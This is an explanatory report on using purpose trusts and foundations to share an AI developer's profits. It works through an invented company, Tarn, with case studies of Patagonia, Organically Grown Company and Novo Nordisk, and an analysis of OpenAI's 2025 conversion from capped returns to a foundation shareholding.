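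The founder can then choose which state's law will govern the trust, and Tarn itself can remain a Delaware company. Delaware law gives the founder freedom in designing the trust but has few ready-made rules, so the deed has to set out most of the structure. Oregon law provides more of the structure, but under the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2598* (2019), the deed must explicitly opt out of the state's rule against perpetuities and cite the subsection that permits this. A founder who copies a Delaware deed without adding the opt-out could end up with a trust that expires after 90 years.

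Wyoming also sets no limit on duration, according to FindLaw, but it has kept the rule that returns surplus property. Illinois may follow Oregon. Its House voted 108–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would create "virtuous trusts" with a similar structure and sent it to the Senate, according to the bill tracker PRIA.

### Choosing the trustees and the enforcer

An Oregon stewardship trust divides the work among a trustee, a committee of at least three people and one or more enforcers. The trustee holds legal title to the shares. The committee decides how to vote them, and therefore who sits on the company's board. An enforcer can take the trustee or the committee to court. Nobody may hold two of these positions. The trustee is a weak check on the committee because it is liable only for wilful misconduct and must follow the committee's instructions, unless they plainly contradict the trust deed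 or the trustee knows they would be a serious breach of duty.

The deed also has to specify how to replace the people in charge. If the committee chooses its own successors, a small majority can become permanent. Suppose three of five members think Tarn should never give money away. When the other two leave, the three can replace them with people who agree, and from then on nobody inside the trust will object. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, an arrangement Morley and colleagues compare to a hospital board. This protects trustees from shareholder pressure, but it leaves the enforcer as the main outside check.

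If the founder appoints all of the trust's members, the trust makes little difference while the founder is alive. Groups with a stake in the company, such as its employees, customers and suppliers, could elect the members instead. But employees may prefer higher wages to donations, so a trust meant to share profits with outsiders needs some members who are not paid by the company and have worked with the intended recipients.

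The enforcer matters all the more because recipients have few rights. In August 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* established that people do not become beneficiaries just by receiving money from a purpose trust. The law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains that a founder can therefore fund people without giving them the right to demand accounts. If Harbour, the invented charity, receives $30 million from Tarn's trust one year and nothing the next, the earlier payment alone does not give it the right to sue.

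Someone with more than a general public interest in the purpose can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the trust deed can take that right away. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the deed can also give the enforcer "exclusive standing", meaning that nobody else may sue. A founder could use both terms and appoint a friend who never objects to anything, leaving a valid trust that nobody enforces in practice.

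In Oregon, the committee can by default dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason. The deed should remove that power and let an outside body choose the next enforcer. It would also help to name two enforcers, Harbour and an independent professional. Harbour would have a strong reason to sue over missed payments, and the professional would have less reason than Harbour to put donations ahead of the rest of the purpose. The deed should let each of them sue alone, since Oregon's enforcers act by majority by default. The founder should set aside money for their lawyers at the start so that Tarn cannot cut off their funding later.

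Someone must also inherit any power to appoint these people. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) reports that Delaware has extended its rules on resignation, removal and appointment to people who hold such powers. The rules can make it unnecessary to go to court, but they don't replace naming a successor whom the founder trusts.

### Votes alone, or votes and profits

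The founder must next decide which rights to transfer. A votes-only trust holds a special share that lets it elect most of the directors but gives it almost no claim on dividends. A profit-holding trust owns ordinary shares, so it also receives dividends.

Suppose Tarn makes $100 million after company tax. Its directors keep $40 million for new products and pay out $60 million. The table shows who gets the money, before any tax on the dividends. In its last column, the trust has the votes and Harbour owns the founder's former claim on profits.

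| | Votes-only trust | Profit-holding trust | Votes in the trust, profits to Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by Tarn | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Founder | $36 million | $0 | $0 |
| Pension fund | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Staff | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Trust | $0 | $36 million | $0 |
| Harbour | $0 | Whatever the trustees give it | $36 million |

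With a votes-only trust, outsiders receive nothing unless the directors choose to donate. If the directors gave away $10 million before declaring the dividend, the founder would receive $6 million less, the pension fund $3 million less and the staff $1 million less. The founder and the pension fund would probably object, and nobody inside the trust would gain by insisting on the donation.

A trust that receives a company's profits has money to give away, but that money may affect how its trustees vote. Trustees who want to fund hospitals may be reluctant to delay a profitable but risky AI system. For this reason, advocates of "steward-ownership", in which people involved in a company control it for its purpose, want to separate votes from profits. A trust set up mainly to keep AI safe is therefore better off without the profits.

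Giving votes and profits to different organisations deals with both problems. The German engineering company Bosch has long done this. In Gary's account, a body of ten people controls 93% of the votes but has no claim on profits, and a charitable foundation holds 92% of the economic rights but no votes. The founder's family holds the remaining votes and economic rights. But the foundation still depends on the company to pay a dividend. If Tarn's directors kept the whole $100 million, every other row in the table would be zero.

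### Paying the founder

A founder can give the shares away, but one who is retiring may want their full value, which is $240 million for 6 million shares at $40 each. The trust starts with no money to buy them. If Tarn paid the founder instead, the pension fund and the staff would bear 40% of the cost, or $96 million, and could sue.

If the trust borrows the money, it can repay the loan only from dividends. Even if Tarn paid out its entire ordinary profit of $20 million a year, the trust would receive $12 million, which just covers 5% interest on $240 million. Until Tarn grew, the trust would have no money left to repay the principal or give away.

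A founder who sells shares to a trust may have to accept a lower price or wait. A trust can gain control in stages. Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, used a loan to buy half its voting shares for its trust, then used its earnings to repay the loan and buy more. A company can also raise money by selling non-voting preferred stock, which pays investors a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

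The most common mistake is promising the seller or the investors too much. If Tarn's founder took $240 million in preferred stock and could demand repayment over three years, Tarn would owe $80 million a year, four times its ordinary profit. It might have to sell itself to raise the money, which is what many founders create a trust to prevent. The terms should let Tarn postpone repayment when it lacks the cash.

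### Writing a rule for dividing profits

The trust deed binds the trustees, not Tarn's directors, so it can control how the trustees use a dividend but cannot make the directors declare one. To make them pay, Tarn needs a payment rule in its charter or in a contract with the recipients. The deed can then require the trustees to vote out any director who ignores the rule, and the enforcer can sue the trustees if they fail to do so.

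The order of payments matters as much as the percentages. The rule Gary describes puts reinvestment first, followed by debt, cash reserves, the basic dividend on preferred stock, variable pay and investors' requests for their money back. Shareholders and other groups then divide what is left. This order is sensible for a food distributor, but an AI developer can always find another data centre to build, so recipients who come after reinvestment may never be paid.

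One remedy is to limit reinvestment. A simpler one is to pay recipients a percentage of profit before anything else, as a windfall function does. At 10%, they would receive $10 million of Tarn's $100 million profit, whatever the directors wanted to build.

### Restricting amendments

A perpetual trust may still be changeable. The Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts* allows a trust's purpose to be altered only through a written agreement among those with a say in the trust, or through the Court of Chancery in the narrow cases shown in the first table. Every serving enforcer must agree to the change, or at least not object. If the enforcer is friendly, the people running the trust may therefore be able to rewrite its purpose without a judge seeing the change, unless the deed prevents it.

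Oregon requires the whole committee and all the enforcers to agree before changing the trust's purpose or ending it, unless the deed sets another rule. The committee's other default powers weaken this requirement. Suppose four of five members want to sell Tarn to Granite, the larger company that has bid for it before. They can expel the fifth member by a unanimous vote of the other four and dismiss the enforcer by a majority. If the deed also lets them choose the replacements, they can then change the purpose or end the trust.

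The deed should let the trustees correct administrative details easily while protecting the purpose, the recipients' share and the appointment rules. Changes to these protected terms could require the consent of an outside organisation that has nothing to gain from a sale. Gary describes a similar device, the "golden share", which a foundation holds so that it can veto the sale of a company or a change in its structure. The deed should not ban amendments entirely, because a payment formula written in 2026 may make little sense fifty years later.

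Even with a strict deed, the trust's shares need their own vote on harmful charter changes, just as Harbour's would. The deed also has to specify who gets the property if the trust ends. Naming the founder's children would give them a reason to want it to end.

### Tax, and the limit on what foundations can own

Tarn pays company tax before it declares a dividend, and a trust that holds the profits may then pay tax on them again. In 2019, trusts paid the top federal income tax rate of 37% on income above $12,750, while a single person paid it only on income above about $510,000. This is one reason Gary expects companies to reinvest or distribute profits themselves instead of passing them through the trust.

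Most dividends are taxed at a lower top rate, which for a trust is 23.8%, including the tax on investment income. On the $36 million dividend, Tarn's trust could owe nearly $8.6 million, leaving about $27.4 million. An ordinary trust can often pass its income, and the tax on it, to its beneficiaries. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so it may have to pay the tax itself. If the deed directs the income to charities, the trust may be able to deduct those payments, but claiming the deduction can make it subject to the rules for private foundations.

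The founder may also owe federal gift tax, which is 40% of the value given above a lifetime allowance of $15 million for 2026. Giving $240 million of Tarn shares to a noncharitable trust could therefore cost $90 million in tax. The tax should be far lower on a special share with votes but almost no claim on profits, because that share is worth much less. Founders therefore have a tax incentive to keep the profits out of the trust.

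A gift to a charitable foundation would avoid the gift tax, but American law restricts how much of a business a private foundation can own. Before Congress changed the rules in 1969, a wealthy family could give its company to a foundation, take the tax deduction and keep control, while the charity received very little. Now a foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and their relatives, can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares together, or 35% if unrelated people control the company.

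The limit still applies if the foundation is called a trust. An IRS training text describes a hypothetical sole owner who gives 49% of a company to a scholarship trust, takes the deductions and never registers the trust as a charity. Congress applied the foundation rules to such trusts too. By default, Delaware law requires trustees to avoid the taxes that enforce these rules. A founder who wants a trust to keep a large stake therefore needs to settle the trust's tax status before transferring any shares.

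If Tarn's founder gave the whole 60% stake to a foundation, the foundation would normally have five years to sell two thirds of it, worth $160 million. Otherwise it would owe a tax of 10% of the excess, and eventually 200% if it still had not sold. Finding a buyer can be difficult. In one IRS ruling, a trust had failed to sell its excess holdings in time, partly because many buyers did not want less than a majority of the company. Even a successful sale would end the foundation's control of Tarn.

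Since 2018, a foundation has been able to keep a company if it owns all the voting shares, did not buy them, and gives all the operating profit to charity except for a reasonable reserve. The company must also be independent of the donor's family. The exception suits Newman's Own, the food company that inspired it. It would not help Tarn, because the pension fund and the staff own 40% of the shares. It would also suit few AI developers that need to reinvest most of their profits.

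A noncharitable purpose trust avoids the 20% limit because neither the founder nor the trust claims a charitable deduction. A social welfare organisation, another kind of nonprofit, can also own an entire company, and gifts to it are exempt from gift tax, although the donor cannot deduct them from income. Patagonia's owners used both, placing the voting rights in a purpose trust and nearly all the economic rights in a social welfare organisation. Denmark has no comparable limit, so a foundation there can control a company as large as the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

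## What trust-owned and foundation-owned companies have paid out

No AI developer has yet had large, steady profits to pass on to a trust or foundation. The best evidence about what such owners do with money comes from older companies, including a clothing maker, a vegetable distributor and a drug company.

### Patagonia

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he founded, which was worth about $3 billion. Chouinard (2022) explained in *Earth is now our only shareholder* that the Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which is 2% of the company. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work, received the other 98% as nonvoting stock. Each year Holdfast is supposed to get whatever Patagonia has left after reinvesting in the business and saving for emergencies.

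This means the recipients are paid last, and the board decides how much is left for them. Fortune (2022) put Patagonia's profits at roughly $100 million a year at the time of the gift. By November 2025, Patagonia had paid Holdfast $180 million, according to a summary of the company's first full giving report in the trade publication SGB Online. That is around $60 million a year. If profits stayed near $100 million, Holdfast has received about 60% of them, which is generous for a company that could have reinvested everything.

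Patagonia also gives 1% of its sales to grassroots environmental groups, or about $15 million on sales of $1.47 billion in its 2025 financial year. This is much less than the dividend but better protected, because the commitment is in the company's charter and the board can't change it without the trust's approval. Since the amount depends on sales, reinvesting more profit doesn't reduce it.

Holdfast had committed more than $142 million by November 2025, partly to protect millions of acres of land, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard says he's 'working harder than an 87-year-old should'*. About a year after the gift, its awards totaled $71 million, Inside Philanthropy reported in *How the Head of Holdfast Collective Is Giving Away Patagonia's Profits*. Some grants are fairly small and run for years, such as the $1 million over four years that Patagonia (2025)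 announced for the Conservation Lands Foundation, which defends public land in the American West. Recipients may therefore have received much less than $142 million.

The Chouinards still elect and oversee the trust's leaders, guide Holdfast's giving, and hold four of the eleven seats on Patagonia's board. In 2026 Patagonia named the founder's daughter, Claire, as its chair. The payments so far show that a committed family can make the structure work. They are much weaker evidence that Holdfast would still be paid under a board that wanted to keep the money, because Holdfast has no votes and could not replace that board.

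### Organically Grown Company

Few founders can afford to give a company away. Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, had to buy out the farmers and employees who owned it, many of whom were near retirement. *Can a business be owned by its purpose?* (Buckley, 2024) describes the company's 2018 purchase by a perpetual purpose trust as the first of its kind in the United States.

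An employee retirement plan held the company's shares, and federal law required the plan to maximise its assets, so a high enough bid could have forced a sale. The lender RSF Social Finance provided $10 million for the buyout, its largest loan ever, and a $1 million line of credit. According to Massy (2023), in *Case Study*, the company later raised $11 million by selling non-voting shares, which let the trust take full ownership.

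If enough money remains after the company pays investors their base dividend, it can declare an "upside dividend", which it divides among investors, staff, growers, customers and community groups. The company paid these groups $406,000 for 2019, its first full year under this system. After a strong 2020, it returned nearly $2 million in 2021, according to Organically Grown Company's *Governance*. Staff chose to take their part as wellness stipends, and other money funded grants for the food system. The two totals may not be comparable, because the second seems to include the investors' base dividends. The company's account gives the order of payments but not the percentages, so an outsider can't check whether the growers got their share.

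Almost all the people who benefit already do business with the company. An AI developer that copied this formula would share its profits with its engineers, its customers and the companies that rent it computers. Someone who lost a job to its software would get nothing unless the formula included them.

The same inward focus can affect who supervises the trust. In 2023 the owner of Sundance Natural Foods, a grocery store in Eugene, Oregon, with fewer than 90 employees, donated it to a purpose trust. According to Buckley, the first committee consisted of the general manager (the former owner), the produce manager and the IT manager. The office manager was the trustee, and the previous general manager was the enforcer. These people probably care about the store more than any outsider would, but none of them is independent of it. A trust meant to share an AI developer's profits with strangers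 could not rely on such an arrangement.

### Novo Nordisk

Danish foundations have paid out far larger sums. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation has about 77% of the votes but only 28% of the equity, according to *AI Governance* by the venture capital fund Variant. The rest of the equity trades on the stock market. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell the shares that give it control.

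In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation made 2,206 grants worth DKK 10.9 billion and allocated another DKK 0.9 billion to philanthropic investments. The total of DKK 11.8 billion (about €1.6 billion) is more than the $1.4 billion Nvidia would owe for a year under the 2020 windfall schedule, although Novo Nordisk is a much smaller company. The money went to areas including medical research, sustainable food and new technologies. Winners of open competitions received DKK 3.1 billion of the grants.

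Most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's income comes from its companies. Novo Holdings (2026), which manages the foundation's wealth, received DKK 15 billion in dividends from them in 2025 and made another DKK 5.8 billion on other investments. It reported that its income was lower because it received nothing from a Novo Nordisk share buyback that year. The other investments help the foundation keep making grants when the drug business does badly. A foundation that owned only shares in a single AI developer would have no other investments to rely on if that developer did badly.

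The foundation also used its votes in 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen steeply. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave because the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board than they did. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company the next month. The 2025 annual reports of both the foundation and Novo Nordisk (2025) list him as chair.

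The foundation has real control, since investors who owned 72% of the company could not have kept the old board against the foundation's wishes. But the foundation was trying to make the business more successful, which most investors also wanted, even if they disagreed about the method. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a foundation that depends on a company's dividends would replace directors for being too keen on profit.

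The trustees who control a company may want to sell it, as happened at the American chocolate maker Hershey, where a charitable trust has about 81% of the votes. In 2002 the trustees set out to sell Hershey to spread the trust's money across other investments, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. In a noncharitable purpose trust, suing would be the enforcer's job. Variant's essay describes the attempted sale in a footnote, but cites the trust as an owner that has twice refused takeover bids at a premium, $12 billion from Wrigley in 2002 and $23 billion from Mondelez in 2016.

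### Do these companies perform worse?

Foundation-owned companies, which are especially common in Denmark, earn about the same accounting profit as comparable investor-owned companies, take less risk and survive markedly longer, according to Variant's summary of work by the economist Steen Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann. Variant uses this work to argue that investors are wrong when they assume, as they often do, that a company nobody can take over will become lazy.

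The finding on survival needs the most care, because founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 100 are still operating thirty years later, and the founders of ten of those then give their companies to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have survived thirty years, compared with about 9% of the others, even though the foundations did nothing to help them get there. A fair comparison would track each company from the day of the gift, alongside other companies of the same age and financial health. Even then, a founder who plans for the company's next century may have run it more cautiously all along.

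Some of the difference may also come from how studies define survival. A company bought by a rival usually stops being an independent business, so a study can count it as not surviving even if its owners sold at a high price. Companies owned by foundations that can't sell them are never counted this way.

The profit result is more useful to someone designing a commitment because it suggests that foundation ownership doesn't usually ruin a business. Selection probably doesn't explain all of it. But equal profits don't guarantee equal payments to the public. For an AI developer, lower risk might mean more caution about releasing a dangerous system, but it might also mean refusing the enormous, risky investments in computing that keep a company at the frontier.

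### Raising money without giving up control

The biggest difference between these companies and an AI developer is how much outside money they needed. Patagonia's founder had never taken outside money, and Variant says this is why the company could put its stock in a trust. Organically Grown Company financed its entire change of ownership with about $21 million in loans and new shares. Frontier AI developers are often losing money when they raise tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

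Variant argues that locking up control makes this harder, because control is part of what investors pay for. It considers Patagonia's structure incompatible with ordinary venture capital. Early investors in a start-up usually get their money back when another company buys it or it lists on the stock market, and a trust that must keep the whole company rules out both.

Novo Nordisk is a counterexample. It was once the most valuable company in Europe, and its outside shareholders knew when they bought in that they would never control it. Shares with extra votes make this possible. Suppose the founder of Tarn, the invented software company, gives a foundation 6 million shares, which have ten votes each under Tarn's charter. The other 4 million shares, and any new ones Tarn sells, have one vote each.

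| New shares sold | Foundation's part of each dividend | Foundation's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 94% |
| 10 million | 30% | 81% |
| 40 million | 12% | 58% |
| 56 million | 9% | 50% |

After selling 10 million shares, Tarn is close to Novo Nordisk's position. It can sell almost 56 million in total before the foundation loses its majority, but by then the foundation's part of each dividend has fallen from 60% to 9%. Extra votes protect control while a company raises money, but not the recipients' share of the profits. To protect that share too, Tarn would need a payment rule in its charter or in a contract.

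Investors also have more reason to trust Novo Nordisk's foundation than a trust with votes and no money at stake. The foundation needs dividends to make its grants, so it loses when the shareholders lose. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is similar. Variant notes that Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes with about 13% of the equity, and that this stopped a 2024 proposal that most outside shareholders supported. Investors accept his control, presumably in part because he gets richer when they do. Novo Nordisk's success is therefore a good argument for a foundation that shares in an AI developer's profits, but a much weaker one for trustees whose job is to delay a profitable product that might be dangerous.

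Novo Nordisk is also a mature company that has paid dividends and bought back shares, while AI developers are still selling new ones. Investors in a listed company can sell on any trading day, so losing the chance of a takeover matters less to them than to investors in a private start-up. The Danish example is therefore more relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic as they approach the stock market than it was when they were founded, although their earlier investors already have rights that they may not want to give up.

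Variant proposes transferring control in stages. A start-up would first put a protected mission in its charter, then give a trust or foundation more power at fixed milestones, such as a funding round, a new level of AI capability or a stock market listing. The company could raise its first money on fairly normal terms, and later investors would know what was coming. Variant borrowed the idea from cryptocurrency projects that promised to hand control to their users. It admits that those projects have had mixed results and that a few large holders often kept most of the votes. The later stages would have to be binding from the start, because the people who must give up control will have far more to lose by the time each milestone arrives.

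## OpenAI: from capped returns to a foundation's shareholding

Variant wanted start-ups to hand over control in stages as they grew. OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction, starting as a non-profit with no owners and giving investors a larger claim on its future profits as it raised more money. The non-profit has kept the legal right to choose the company's directors throughout.

### The non-profit and the 100-times cap

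Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities generally, benefits all of humanity. A non-profit has no shareholders to claim its surplus. The Markup (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice cited clauses in OpenAI's founding documents under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

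Donations, including about $38 million from Musk, could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and everything above the caps would belong to the non-profit. For the first round of investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times their investment.

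This cap applied only to the first round, though people often describe it as OpenAI's profit cap. OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately and expected the multiples to fall. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

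To limit conflicts of interest, the 2019 structure also allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI warned that it might change the details "as the world changes". The cap was set by agreements among the non-profit, the company and its investors, and the public was not a party to any of them. Those parties could drop the cap if they all agreed, just as Harbour could release Tarn from its windfall clause.

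### How the cap loosened

Evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later showed how much the caps had changed by 2023. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the cap on its return at $92 billion, about seven times the investment. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that this cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

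A limit that rises 20% a year doubles in less than four years. If Microsoft had been paid nothing, its limit after fifteen rises would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 109 times its investment. That is above the first investors' multiple, although Microsoft's limit started far below it.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the total of the caps under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion. This included $6.08 billion for the non-profit itself, 100 times the $60.8 million value of the intellectual property it had contributed. The non-profit would get about 2% of the first $275 billion and everything after that. Schizer pointed out that the yearly increases in the caps would come out of the non-profit's share.

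Musk argued that the 2023 investment had removed the caps, according to the Daily Journal, but Microsoft's memo suggests that it only loosened them. GeekWire reports that the 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

### The October 2025 conversion

OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's control and compensate it with shares. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports of a stake worth about $37.5 billion. Delaware's attorney general opened a review in October 2024, and in April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. The next month OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. In September OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, promised the non-profit a stake worth more than $100 billion (*Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025).

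OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary stock with uncapped returns. Under the old terms, Microsoft's returns would have been capped at $110 billion after one 20% rise in the limit. Its shares were already worth about $135 billion.

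The foundation also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical protection against the risks of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). It set no deadline for spending the money.

The foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Under a typical warrant, Harbour might have the right to buy 1 million Tarn shares in 15 years at $400 each, ten times today's price of $40. If the price is then $390, the right is worthless. At $500, Harbour gains $100 a share, or $100 million, which Tarn can settle by giving it 200,000 shares. At $800, Harbour gains $400 million, or 500,000 shares.

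The warrant pays nothing unless OpenAI's share price grows by an average of more than 16.6% a year until 2040. If the price rises twelvefold by 2035 but falls to nine times its starting level by 2040, the foundation gets nothing from the warrant. Selling new shares would make the trigger harder to reach. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the conversion, so it would need to be worth over $5 trillion with the same number of shares, or over $10 trillion with twice as many.

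### What the non-profit would get under each arrangement

Let P be the total returns OpenAI ever produces for everyone with a claim on them, and K the sum of the investors' and employees' caps. Ignoring the non-profit's own small capped claim, the two arrangements give it:

old: max(0, P − K)

new: 0.26 × P, before dilution and the warrant

The amounts are equal when P − K = 0.26P, which means P = K ÷ 0.74. The table uses an illustrative K of $1 trillion.

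| Total returns (P) | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old arrangement resembled a windfall function with a rate of zero up to K and 100% above it. The conversion gave the non-profit considerably more if OpenAI does moderately well and much less if it becomes the kind of company windfall clauses are meant for. If the only possible outcomes were $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the old arrangement would be worth more to the non-profit on average whenever the larger had more than about a 4% chance. The warrant helps in the best cases, but the foundation would need to own 90% of the company to match the old arrangement at $10 trillion.

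Nobody outside the deal knows K exactly. Schizer's figure of $275 billion was evidence for one side of a lawsuit, and it covers only the 2023 agreement, not later investors. It would also have grown by 20% a year, minus whatever OpenAI had already paid. If K were $275 billion and total returns were $500 billion, the caps would have left the non-profit $225 billion, far more than its $130 billion in shares. With the same total returns but K above $370 billion, the shares would be worth more than what the caps left. Two rises of 20% would have been enough to take K from $275 billion to above $370 billion.

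At $10 trillion, the new arrangement would be better for the non-profit only if K exceeded $7.4 trillion. Starting from $275 billion, K would take about 18 years to reach that level, rising 20% a year with nothing paid out. So the caps could have left the non-profit with less than the new arrangement even after an enormous windfall, but only if the windfall arrived very late.

New investors reduce the non-profit's share under either arrangement, because each one added another cap to K under the old arrangement and lowers the foundation's percentage under the new one. That percentage seems to have fallen already from 26% to about 23%. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and OpenAI's representatives testified that the foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion, which implies the lower figure.

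### Was the deal fair to the charity?

Critics focused on the profits above the caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the non-profit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. The journalist Garrison Lovely emphasised in his newsletter, Obsolete, that regulators had let OpenAI remove caps that might one day have sent the non-profit trillions. Civil society leaders, former employees and Nobel laureates had argued in an earlier open letter that no price could make up for the non-profit losing control of OpenAI. That argument became somewhat weaker when the non-profit kept its right to appoint directors.

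Before agreeing the final terms, OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that its opponents had "serious misconceptions". Taylor later presented the shares as a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", since the foundation no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. OpenAI also says that the non-profit's board consulted independent financial advisers and approved the deal unanimously.

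At Musk's trial Taylor added that the new company can attract a wider range of investors, which makes it more likely to achieve its mission. If the caps would have left OpenAI short of money, comparing the two arrangements at the same P understates the benefit of the new one. Suppose OpenAI produces $10 trillion without caps and the foundation gets $2.6 trillion of it. With K at $1 trillion, a capped OpenAI would have to produce $3.6 trillion to give the non-profit as much. In this example, the conversion was worthwhile for the non-profit if keeping the caps would have reduced total returns by more than 64%.

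OpenAI had raised a great deal of money with caps on returns in place, but by 2025 investors had become less willing to accept them. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Lovely wrote that OpenAI might have to return $26.6 billion if its investors did not approve the new plan, and expected them to approve it in exchange for the end of the caps. The non-profit was therefore negotiating with investors who could have taken back money the company needed.

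Outsiders will find it hard to judge the price. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, but the announcement of the result didn't include a value for what the non-profit gave up. California's agreement with OpenAI doesn't include one either, and it relies on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was financially fair to the non-profit. It seems reasonable to ask for the valuation to be published when a charity gives up a claim that might be worth trillions.

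### What the attorneys general required

In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that the state obtained for not objecting. California set out a longer version in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main conditions are these:

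| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through special Class N shares |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the foundation and publishes a report on its progress at least once a year |
| Safety | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission; a foundation committee can halt the release of a model |
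| Major changes | The foundation must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission and, with some exceptions, any new shares that vote for directors |
| Support | The company gives the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge |
| State oversight | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state |

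These terms are much stronger than Delaware's default rules for a PBC. Directors can't weigh safety against profit. A public official can take disputes over the California agreement to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end that agreement alone. The foundation's veto also covers harmful changes to its Class N rights "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes the merger loophole that has defeated weaker charters.

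The free support deals with one of Lovely's concerns. He had predicted that the non-profit would spend much of its new money on OpenAI's services for other non-profits and governments. The company now has to provide what the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides.

There are gaps, however. California can use the 21 days to object or go to court, but it has no veto. The foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and with them the foundation's control. The conditions protect control far better than they protect money, because they don't require the company to pay dividends or the foundation to give away any particular amount. When the directors decide between a dividend and a new data centre, they can use the ordinary balancing that every PBC allows, unless the decision concerns safety or security.

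### Who controls the foundation

The foundation's control of the company depends on who sits on the foundation's board. After the conversion, the foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance".

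Seven of the eight directors owe duties to both the foundation and the company, so they are on both sides of any disagreement about money, such as when the foundation needs cash for grants and the company would rather reinvest. The California agreement requires them to take annual training on those duties. That is a weaker safeguard than the 2019 rule that kept directors with a financial stake from voting on payouts.

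Both states also required that a second foundation director be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. A new director who stays off the company's board would satisfy Delaware's wording, but California's requires that the person serving only on the foundation's board be someone who was already a director in October 2025.

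Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The non-profit did try to use its power once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, citing a lack of candour. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days.

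Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. Most of those directors then left. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, admitted in court that he had opposed some candidates to replace them and supported others, but said that OpenAI's insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. One person he suggested, Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board.

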